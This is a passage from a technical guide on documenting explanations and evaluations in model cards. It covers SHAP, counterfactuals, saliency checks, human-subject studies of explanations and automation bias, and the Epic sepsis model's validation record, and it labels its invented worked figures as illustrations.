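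The two reductions add up to 28 points, more than the whole difference of 20, because each includes the 8-point interaction. A lender can therefore tell the applicant what each change would achieve by itself, or divide the difference into parts that add up to 20, but it cannot do both here with one set of figures.

Both figures describe the model's behaviour, not causes in the world. The 12 points describe what the model would predict with a different number in the income field. For example, the model may use income mainly as a sign of a secure job. If the applicant took on insecure evening work, her higher income would lower her predicted risk, but her chance of repaying might hardly change. Rudin also notes that these explanations are about how a model works, not how the world works.

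### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines this as a statement that the output would have been different if certain inputs had taken other values and the rest had stayed the same. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

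To produce a counterfactual explanation, the lender needs the model, the applicant's data, the result the applicant wants, a list of inputs that may change, and a way to compare the sizes of changes. The lender then searches for the smallest change that gives that result. This can be done without access to the model's internal workings.

The smallest change may be useless to the applicant. Suppose the lender approves risks of up to 15%. Matching the reference income would lower her risk only to 18%, which is still too high. Matching the reference payment record would lower it to 14%, but she cannot undo payments she has already missed. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several different counterfactuals and considering which inputs a person can change. They also suggest changing related inputs together, such as income and career, to keep the scenario realistic.

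Rudin doubts that counterfactuals are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the "minimal" change may differ from person to person. Paying off $1,000 of debt is easy for one applicant and impossible for another, and the lender's data may not show which. A counterfactual also holds only for the model that produced it. The lender may still refuse an applicant who returns with a higher income if it has retrained the model since, so it should not present the explanation as a promise.

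### Saliency maps and prototypes

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, often by calculating how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. It can show that a model relies on the wrong part of the picture. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that used the word "portable" in the image, which referred to the X-ray equipment.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influence the model's output, but not how the model uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a photograph of a dog. A provider that publishes maps only for correct labels would hide this problem, so the model card for an imaging model should also include maps for some wrong labels.

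Prototype networks explain how they classify an image by comparing parts of it with pieces of other images. During training, the network selects pieces of training images that are typical of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it finds parts that resemble these pieces and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. The explanation is not post hoc, because the comparisons are part of the model's calculation. But *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the features being compared often come from a pretrained black-box network. A reader can therefore see which two patches matched, but not why the network rated them as similar.

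For tables of data, the nearest-neighbours method bases its prediction on the most similar past cases. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) observes that this suits medicine and law, where people already check decisions against earlier ones. A hospital that shows staff such cases has to protect the earlier patients' privacy.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

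Rudin argues that developers should not use opaque models with post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions if they can build an interpretable model instead. She argues mainly that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, they are wrong 10% of the time, and a reader can't tell whether a given explanation is one of the wrong ones.

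A model that imitates another model's outputs may not explain them, because it can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Rudin thinks this misled the news organisation ProPublica when it investigated COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

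Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results let her team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. On data from Broward County in Florida, the short CORELS rule list had similar error rates to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If each of 130 entries had a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms would contain at least one.

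Rudin uses the "Rashomon set", the collection of all models that predict about equally well on a given dataset, to explain why simple, accurate models should exist. When the set contains many different models, at least one of them is probably simple. She presents this as a theory about what often happens, so it does not guarantee that a particular hospital will find such a model.

One reply is that patients need good outcomes more than they need explanations. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports the view of Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. This argument is convincing if the hospital has evidence about patient outcomes. A higher test score is weaker evidence, because staff may overlook errors in an opaque model that they would have caught in a readable one.

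Another reply is that interpretable models are less transparent than they appear. The Brisbane nurses felt that nobody understood their early-warning tool, although it was a simple score, and the problems with EBMs and decision trees also support this view. But these problems have remedies. A hospital can show how a score is calculated, and software can remove unnecessary conditions from a tree's explanation. With an opaque model, the provider must first establish that the explanation is true.

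Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful, and ask only that it match the model's behaviour near the case in question. That is enough for a developer looking for quirks such as reliance on the word "Posting", but it is less reassuring for a refused applicant, who has only one explanation and needs it to be right.

Rudin proposes two policies. The stricter would prohibit opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable methods too, which a model card could do in a sentence. For the hospital alert, the card might state that the opaque model catches 80 of every 100 patients who deteriorate and that an EBM with the same number of false alarms catches 78. The hospital could then decide whether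 catching two more patients in every 100 justifies using a score that its staff cannot follow.

### How large is the accuracy gap?

For tabular data, the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models depends on which opaque model is used in the comparison. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven generalized additive models (GAMs) and seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

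Newer opaque models have a clearer lead. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, created a continuously updated benchmark of 51 datasets, which they selected by hand from 1,053. It rates methods by Elo, a system in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce a leaderboard of 99 entries in a report from October 2026. Four of them show the range:

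| Method | Elo | Average improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the top foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, a combination of many decision trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

*TabPFN-3* (2026) defines improvability as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given method's on the same dataset. If an EBM had an error of 0.10 and an improvability of 20.6%, the best method's error would be about 0.08.

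The ratings imply that an EBM would beat LightGBM on about 29% of datasets, and the two are close in improvability. An EBM would beat Kumo-Tabular only about 2% of the time. A tabular foundation model learns in advance from many other tables, then makes predictions for a new one without further training. Rudin wrote before such models existed, and her claim that opaque models have little advantage on structured data is harder to defend now.

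The benchmark is a limited guide to high-risk uses. It splits each dataset at random, so it does not test how well a model performs when patients or borrowers change over time. The EBM entry also combines several tuned EBMs, which are harder to inspect than one. A lender or hospital still has to measure the gap on its own data.

A developer should also try more than one interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default or deterioration, no method was consistently best. Testing only a weak interpretable model can make the performance gap between interpretable and opaque models look much larger than it is. On one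 dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), the opaque method XGBoost scored 0.942 out of 1 and logistic regression only 0.476, but a decision tree scored 0.844 and the paper's own interpretable network 0.878.

Interpretable image models have been getting closer to black boxes in accuracy. In July 2025, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* still described matching black boxes as an unresolved challenge. A year later, *OPAL* added prototypes to standard image networks and equalled or beat the unmodified networks in 39 of 45 tests, with an average gain of 2.94 percentage points. The tests covered five datasets of closely similar categories and compared each network with its own unmodified version, which may not be the best black box available.

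Results in medicine are more mixed. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, notes that the models in several studies matched black boxes, but had more complex designs and training. Of the 22 studies on classification, 17 explained outputs through parts of images or past cases. None of the 27 studies on segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour, for example) did so. A hospital that wants such explanations will have far more choice among tools that classify scans than among tools that outline tumours.

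### What the card must record

For the credit model, the card's entry on explanations might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Method and version | Exact Shapley values, calculated from all four combinations of the two inputs, for version 2.1 of the credit model |
| Reference data | One reference applicant with an income of €3,000 a month and no missed payments; predicted risk 10% |
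| What the explanation means | How many percentage points each input adds between 10% and the applicant's own predicted risk, averaged over both orders |
| What readers may not infer | That changing an input would change the risk by the amount of its contribution; that the input causes people to default |
| Interpretable alternative | Accuracy of the best interpretable model on the same test data |

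Other methods need further details. For LIME, the card should give the number of variations, the weighting, and how much the explanation changes between runs. For SHAP with a larger reference dataset, it should describe the people in the data, when the provider collected them, and whether the calculation treats inputs as independent. For counterfactual explanations, it should list the inputs the search may change and state that a new version of the model may give a different answer.

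The explanation method also needs its own version history. If the lender replaces the reference applicant, the contributions can change for every later applicant, even though the model and its accuracy figures stay the same.

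## Testing an explanation before it goes into the card

Before filling in the model card, a provider should test whether its explanations of the model's outputs match the model and whether they help the people who use them. It should run both tests because an explanation can pass one and fail the other.

### Fidelity

The provider can test local fidelity, which is how well the explanation of one output matches the model, by removing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. Suppose the nurse's screen lists breathing rate and oxygen level as the main reasons for the score of 0.50. The provider replaces both readings with typical values and runs the model again. If the score falls to 0.22, while replacing two random readings lowers it only to 0.46 on average, the explanation has identified inputs that matter. If both changes lower the score by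 about the same amount, the ranking is no better than chance. The provider should repeat this test for several hundred patients, because almost any method looks good on a few chosen cases.

The replacement values can create combinations that no real patient could have, and the model may react to those rather than to the missing information. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) describes an alternative called "remove and retrain", which trains the model with and without the top-ranked inputs. If accuracy hardly drops without them, they probably weren't very important. A hospital can't run this test on a vendor's product, because retraining requires access to the model. The retrained model is also a different model, and it may make up for a missing breathing rate by relying more on oxygen level.

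Global fidelity matters when the provider explains the whole model with a simpler stand-in, such as a short decision tree. The provider measures it by running both on new patients and counting how often they agree. In the invented test of the hospital alert, the alert fired for 170 of 1,000 patients, so a stand-in that never raised an alert would agree with the model 83% of the time. The card should therefore report agreement separately for patients who triggered an alert and those who did not.

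### Consistency and robustness

A consistent method gives the same explanation when nothing has changed. LIME and many versions of SHAP sample at random, so the provider should run them twice on the same patient and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues devised several measures for comparing different methods, and these work equally well for two runs of one method. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* inputs that appear in both explanations, *A* and *B*:

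$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only inputs that hold the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts only shared inputs that push the score in the same direction in both runs. Suppose the first run lists breathing rate, oxygen level and age, and the second lists breathing rate, age and pulse. Feature agreement is two thirds, because two of the three inputs appear in both lists, and rank agreement is one third, because only breathing rate keeps its position. A nurse who reopened the record would see a different second reason for the same patient.

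A robust explanation stays roughly the same after a trivial change in the input. The provider might change a pulse of 92 to 93, confirm that the score has barely moved, and use the same measures to compare the two explanations. Checking the score is essential because some models' scores jump at certain input values, and a faithful explanation should then change sharply too.

An explanation also has to withstand deliberate manipulation. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that post-hoc explanations can hide a model's bias. An explanation that shows no bias is therefore poor evidence that a lender's model treats people fairly, and an auditor should compare results across groups directly.

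### Saliency maps that survive a scrambled model

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a model, are easy to believe because they often outline the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the model. They replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A fully randomized network no longer has what it learned in training, so its maps should look quite different from the originals.

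Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps throughout. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the maps again. If a method's maps stay the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, the maps can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

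The failing methods behaved much like an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. This is hard to catch by eye. With a method called integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after several of the model's layers had been scrambled, even though the correlation between the old and new values, signs included, had dropped to zero almost at once. A provider should therefore measure how similar the maps are as well as look at them.

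*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the correct label. A provider of a chest X-ray model should therefore run the test on chest X-rays rather than rely on results for photographs of birds.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. A map of noise generated from the model's weights would pass, because it would change completely when the weights changed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on its own image model, found low similarity between the maps from before and after scrambling, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees", but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

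### When two methods disagree

Many developers check an explanation by running a second explanation method. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen them disagree. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes had a negative rank correlation, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches similarly (a rank correlation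 of 0.90), but two gradient methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they settle such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) replies that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". The credit model's 8 and 12 points for income are an example. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that methods can also disagree because they use different baselines. Before treating a disagreement as a fault, the provider should check that both methods explain the same output, group the inputs in the same way, and use the same baseline and settings.

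This accounts for much of the disagreement, but it doesn't help a refused applicant, who receives one list of reasons and no baseline. The lender has to choose a method for her and record the choice in the card. Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful to the model. For example, if both treat income and employment as independent, they can make the same mistake.

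### Does seeing the calculation help people catch errors?

People can read an inherently interpretable model's calculation directly, so its fidelity is not in doubt. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing the calculation helps people use a model well. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York City, most of them with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments, and those with a model saw the same predictions. Their model used either two inputs or eight, and they saw either its full calculation or only its output.

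People who saw the two-input calculation were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box. The model greatly overestimated the price of an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. More importantly, people who had seen the calculation corrected this error less than people who had not, and the same was true in a second experiment with lower prices.

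Information overload seems to be the cause. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the calculation also corrected errors better in the third experiment, where they had to make their own estimates before seeing the model. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff will notice a model's mistakes just because its calculation is on the screen.

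### Explanations and the accuracy of decisions

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested explanations where people and an AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. About 100 people in each condition judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence alone for book reviews or law school admission questions either.

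For the beer reviews and the law questions, those averages combine two opposite effects, since explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, the explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were obvious to most readers.

These participants were online workers with little at stake, but clinicians had similar trouble. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from written cases how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model and some with a deliberately biased one. Half of the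 clinicians also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

| What clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs. Clinicians could have dismissed the prediction on that basis, but many did not. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the lost points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave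 clinicians worse off than with no AI.

### Automation bias

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) explains that automation bias, or over-reliance on a system, produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice without checking it, as when a nurse calls a doctor about a score that came from a mistyped breathing rate. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning. The Brisbane nurses who held back because a worrying patient had not reached the threshold risked this second kind of error.

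People rely on a system more when its output is hard to check and when it is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product might be wrong less often, so these figures do not predict accuracy in a clinic, but they do show that expertise only partly protects against wrong suggestions.

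An explanation might reduce automation bias by giving people something to check, or increase it by making wrong advice more convincing. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations are often not enough to reduce the bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could even add to misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a radiography study that gave participants heatmaps and the AI's decision. Students' accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 when it was wrong. A hospital that tests explanations only on experienced nurses may therefore miss the staff most at risk.

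### Where explanations have helped

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result in favour of explanations. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, with or without help from the language model GPT-4. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw an answer with little or no explanation.

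Some of this gain may have come from more accurate answers, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it did not. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether the answer and the explanation were correct, but the advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong. The steps also did not help radiologists reject bad advice. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the AI in about 30% of cases with the steps and 31% with the plain answer. With a list of five possible diagnoses, they followed its first choice 80% of the time.

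Explanations can also help people decide when to delegate a task to an AI. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made repeated predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. This may not apply to a nurse responding to an alert, because the nurse can't delegate the patient's care to it.

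Other positive results come from easier tests. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so more agreement with the AI automatically meant more accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

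*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People did better with explained AI advice than with no help, but only slightly better than with unexplained advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

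Feedback may explain some of the variation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies and compared each human–AI team with the better of the person or the AI alone. Teams did about 0.31 standard deviations worse when people got explanations but were never told the correct answers. They did about 0.30 better when people got both, although the interval around that estimate included zero. Only ten of the studies gave any feedback and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The beer-review teams received feedback after every review and beat both the AI and unaided people, but teams without explanations did just as well.

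A hospital could give nurses feedback by showing them what happened to the patients they assessed. But outcomes can mislead, because a patient who recovers after prompt treatment looks the same in the records as one who was never in danger.

### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

An explanation that users find clear may not help them make better decisions. Asking whether they like it is easy and often gets positive answers, but it doesn't test whether their decisions improve. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 70% of people judging beer reviews found the AI useful when it came with explanations written by a person, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

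Users' confidence is no better as a measure. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They tended to feel more confident with the AI, but their confidence did not depend on whether its advice was correct.

How people use an explanation may be more informative. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used an AI's explanations more reported relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. The correlation with explanation use was weak (0.26) and does not show which caused the other. Still, the finding is a reason to put the patient's readings beside the stated reasons, so the nurse can check the reasons against the readings.

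Ratings are useful for finding confusing words and cluttered screens. The provider should report them separately from the results on decisions.

### A test plan for the hospital alert

The provider and the hospital can test the explanation on past cases before any patient depends on it.

1. Recruit nurses from the wards that will use the alert, both new and experienced. NIST advises that people in such tests should reflect the population where the system will operate, and that they should give informed consent.
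2. Select past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. Include equal numbers of correct alerts, false alarms, missed patients and patients whom the model correctly left alone.
3. Let each nurse judge half of the cases with the score alone and half with the score and its reasons, in random order. A different random half for each nurse prevents easy cases from favouring one condition.
4. Record whether she would call a doctor before she sees the score, what the system showed, and whether she would call afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends this record because it reveals changes from right to wrong as well as useful corrections.
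5. Add a few cases with false reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases by shuffling the inputs and their contributions without telling the clinicians. If nurses do equally well with shuffled reasons, the content of the real ones is not what helps them.

Step 4 has a drawback. On the ward, the alert usually arrives before the nurse has formed an opinion, and the apartment experiments suggest that people catch more errors when they make their own estimate first. The hospital should therefore skip the first decision in some of the cases and check whether the results get worse.

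These invented figures show what the results might look like. A decision is correct if the nurse calls a doctor for a patient who later deteriorated, or does not call for one who stayed well.

| Type of case | Frequency per 1,000 patients | Correct decisions, score only | Correct decisions, score and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, patient deteriorated | 80 | 85% | 85% |
| Alert, patient stayed well | 90 | 50% | 40% |
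| No alert, patient deteriorated | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| No alert, patient stayed well | 810 | 80% | 90% |

When each type of case is weighted by how common it is, accuracy rises from 77% to 84%, and the provider could advertise the explanation as a success. Nurses would make 72 fewer needless calls per 1,000 patients. But they would call a doctor for only 72 of the 100 patients who deteriorate, down from 78, because they ignore their own worries when they read reassuring reasons for a low score. The hospital has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, but it can't see the trade-off from the overall accuracy figure.

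The hospital also needs nearly 400 judgements in each condition to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in one type of case. Forty nurses could supply them if each judged ten such cases with reasons and ten without, but the hospital should aim for more because one nurse's answers tend to resemble each other.

### What to write in the card

The card should give the results for the model and for the people who use it, including the unfavourable ones. With further invented figures, the entries for the alert might be:

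| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Local fidelity | Replacing the two top-ranked readings lowered the score by 0.21 on average; replacing two at random lowered it by 0.03 (500 patients) |
| Consistency | Two runs on the same patient shared 96% of their top three reasons |
| Robustness | After changes too small to move the score by 0.01, explanations shared 91% of their top three reasons |
| Who took part | 40 nurses from two hospitals, 80 past cases each |
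| Decisions when the model was right | With reasons, nurses made fewer needless calls and missed no more patients |
| Decisions when the model was wrong | With reasons, correct decisions fell from 50% to 40% for false alarms and from 50% to 20% for missed patients |
| Not tested | Night shifts; nurses who have used the alert for months |

If the explanation fails the fidelity test, the provider should take it off the screen, because the nurse at the bedside will not see a warning in the card. The provider can then write in the card: "This version does not give reasons for individual scores. We tested SHAP values on 500 patients, and the top-ranked readings affected the score no more than readings chosen at random."

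A faithful explanation that does not improve nurses' decisions may still be useful to engineers and auditors. The card should say that the explanation is for them and that tests found no benefit for nurses. If the explanation makes decisions worse when the model is wrong, as in the invented results, the provider should change the design and test it again. It might stop showing reasons for low scores, or flag unusual readings with a note like the one that helped people with the odd apartments.

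American law entitles refused applicants to accurate reasons, so a lender whose explanation method fails the fidelity test can't just remove the explanations. It needs a better method or a model it can explain.

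## Reporting evaluation results and limitations

An explanation can be faithful to a model that misses half of the patients it should identify. The card therefore also needs to report how well the model predicts, and to describe the test in enough detail for a hospital to judge whether the results apply to its own wards.

### Seven facts behind a number

A hospital that reads "sensitivity 80%" on the alert's model card needs seven more facts before it can rely on the figure. The example entries are invented.

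| Fact | Why it matters | Example entry for the hospital alert |
|---|---|---|
| Data and dates | Patients and treatments change | 1,000 adult inpatients at one hospital, January to March 2026 |
| Selection of cases | Exclusions can remove the hardest patients | All admissions to general wards, except 42 patients with no vital signs on record |
| Correct answer | Another definition can give another result | Death, cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of the score |
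| Metric and reason | Each metric ignores some errors | Sensitivity, because a missed patient is the worst error; specificity, because false alarms waste staff time |
| Threshold | Error rates depend on it | 0.30, which the provider fixed before the test |
| Uncertainty | A small test can be lucky | 95% interval for sensitivity: 71% to 87% |
| Who ran the test | The seller has an interest in the result | The provider's own staff; nobody else has repeated it |

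NIST advises organisations to record how they chose their metrics and which others they considered but did not use. This makes it harder for a provider to calculate ten metrics and publish only the best two. If outsiders ran a test, the card should also describe what access they had to the model. Amironesei and Dunietz include this in an optional field. A tester who sees only the model's scores can count errors but may not discover, for example, that the model uses doctors' antibiotic orders as an input.

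### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic, a medical records company, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Epic's documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

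In 2021 a University of Michigan team published what it described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the university's own health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. The model's AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the hospital's threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, meaning it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and a specificity of 83%. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations.

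Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and removed alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

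Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

The point about the threshold is weak, because with a higher threshold the model would have missed even more patients with sepsis, and the AUC would have been the same, since it covers all thresholds. Identifying the 183 patients is a real benefit, but the model raised alerts in about 38 hospitalizations for each one it identified.

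### What tests of the revised model found

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version was better at every site and every threshold, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The sites still differed a great deal:

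| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. A provider that recommends one threshold to every customer therefore can't promise them all the same sensitivity.

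The last row multiplies the 60% by the share of cases that remained in the test. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. This is a fair way to test the scores, but a hospital also has to care for the patients left out. With those patients included, the model gave a usable warning for only about 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

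A sepsis model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated one set of scores from 198,494 encounters against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under one common in research, and 0.85 under one for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

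Results also varied by setting. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where patients are harder to rank because nearly all of them are very ill. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline from week to week, but their test ran from March to August and did not cover the winter months.

They also hid the scores from staff, which avoids a problem in the four-site test. A visible alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders then count as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not rise after the new version went live.

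These studies measured how good the predictions were, not whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests the Epic model reduced deaths, and they consider that study to have a high risk of bias.

### When accuracy and AUC look good

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. The hospital alert was right about 80 patients who deteriorated and 810 who did not, so its accuracy is 89%. A system that never raised an alert would be right about all 900 patients who stayed well, for an accuracy of 90%.

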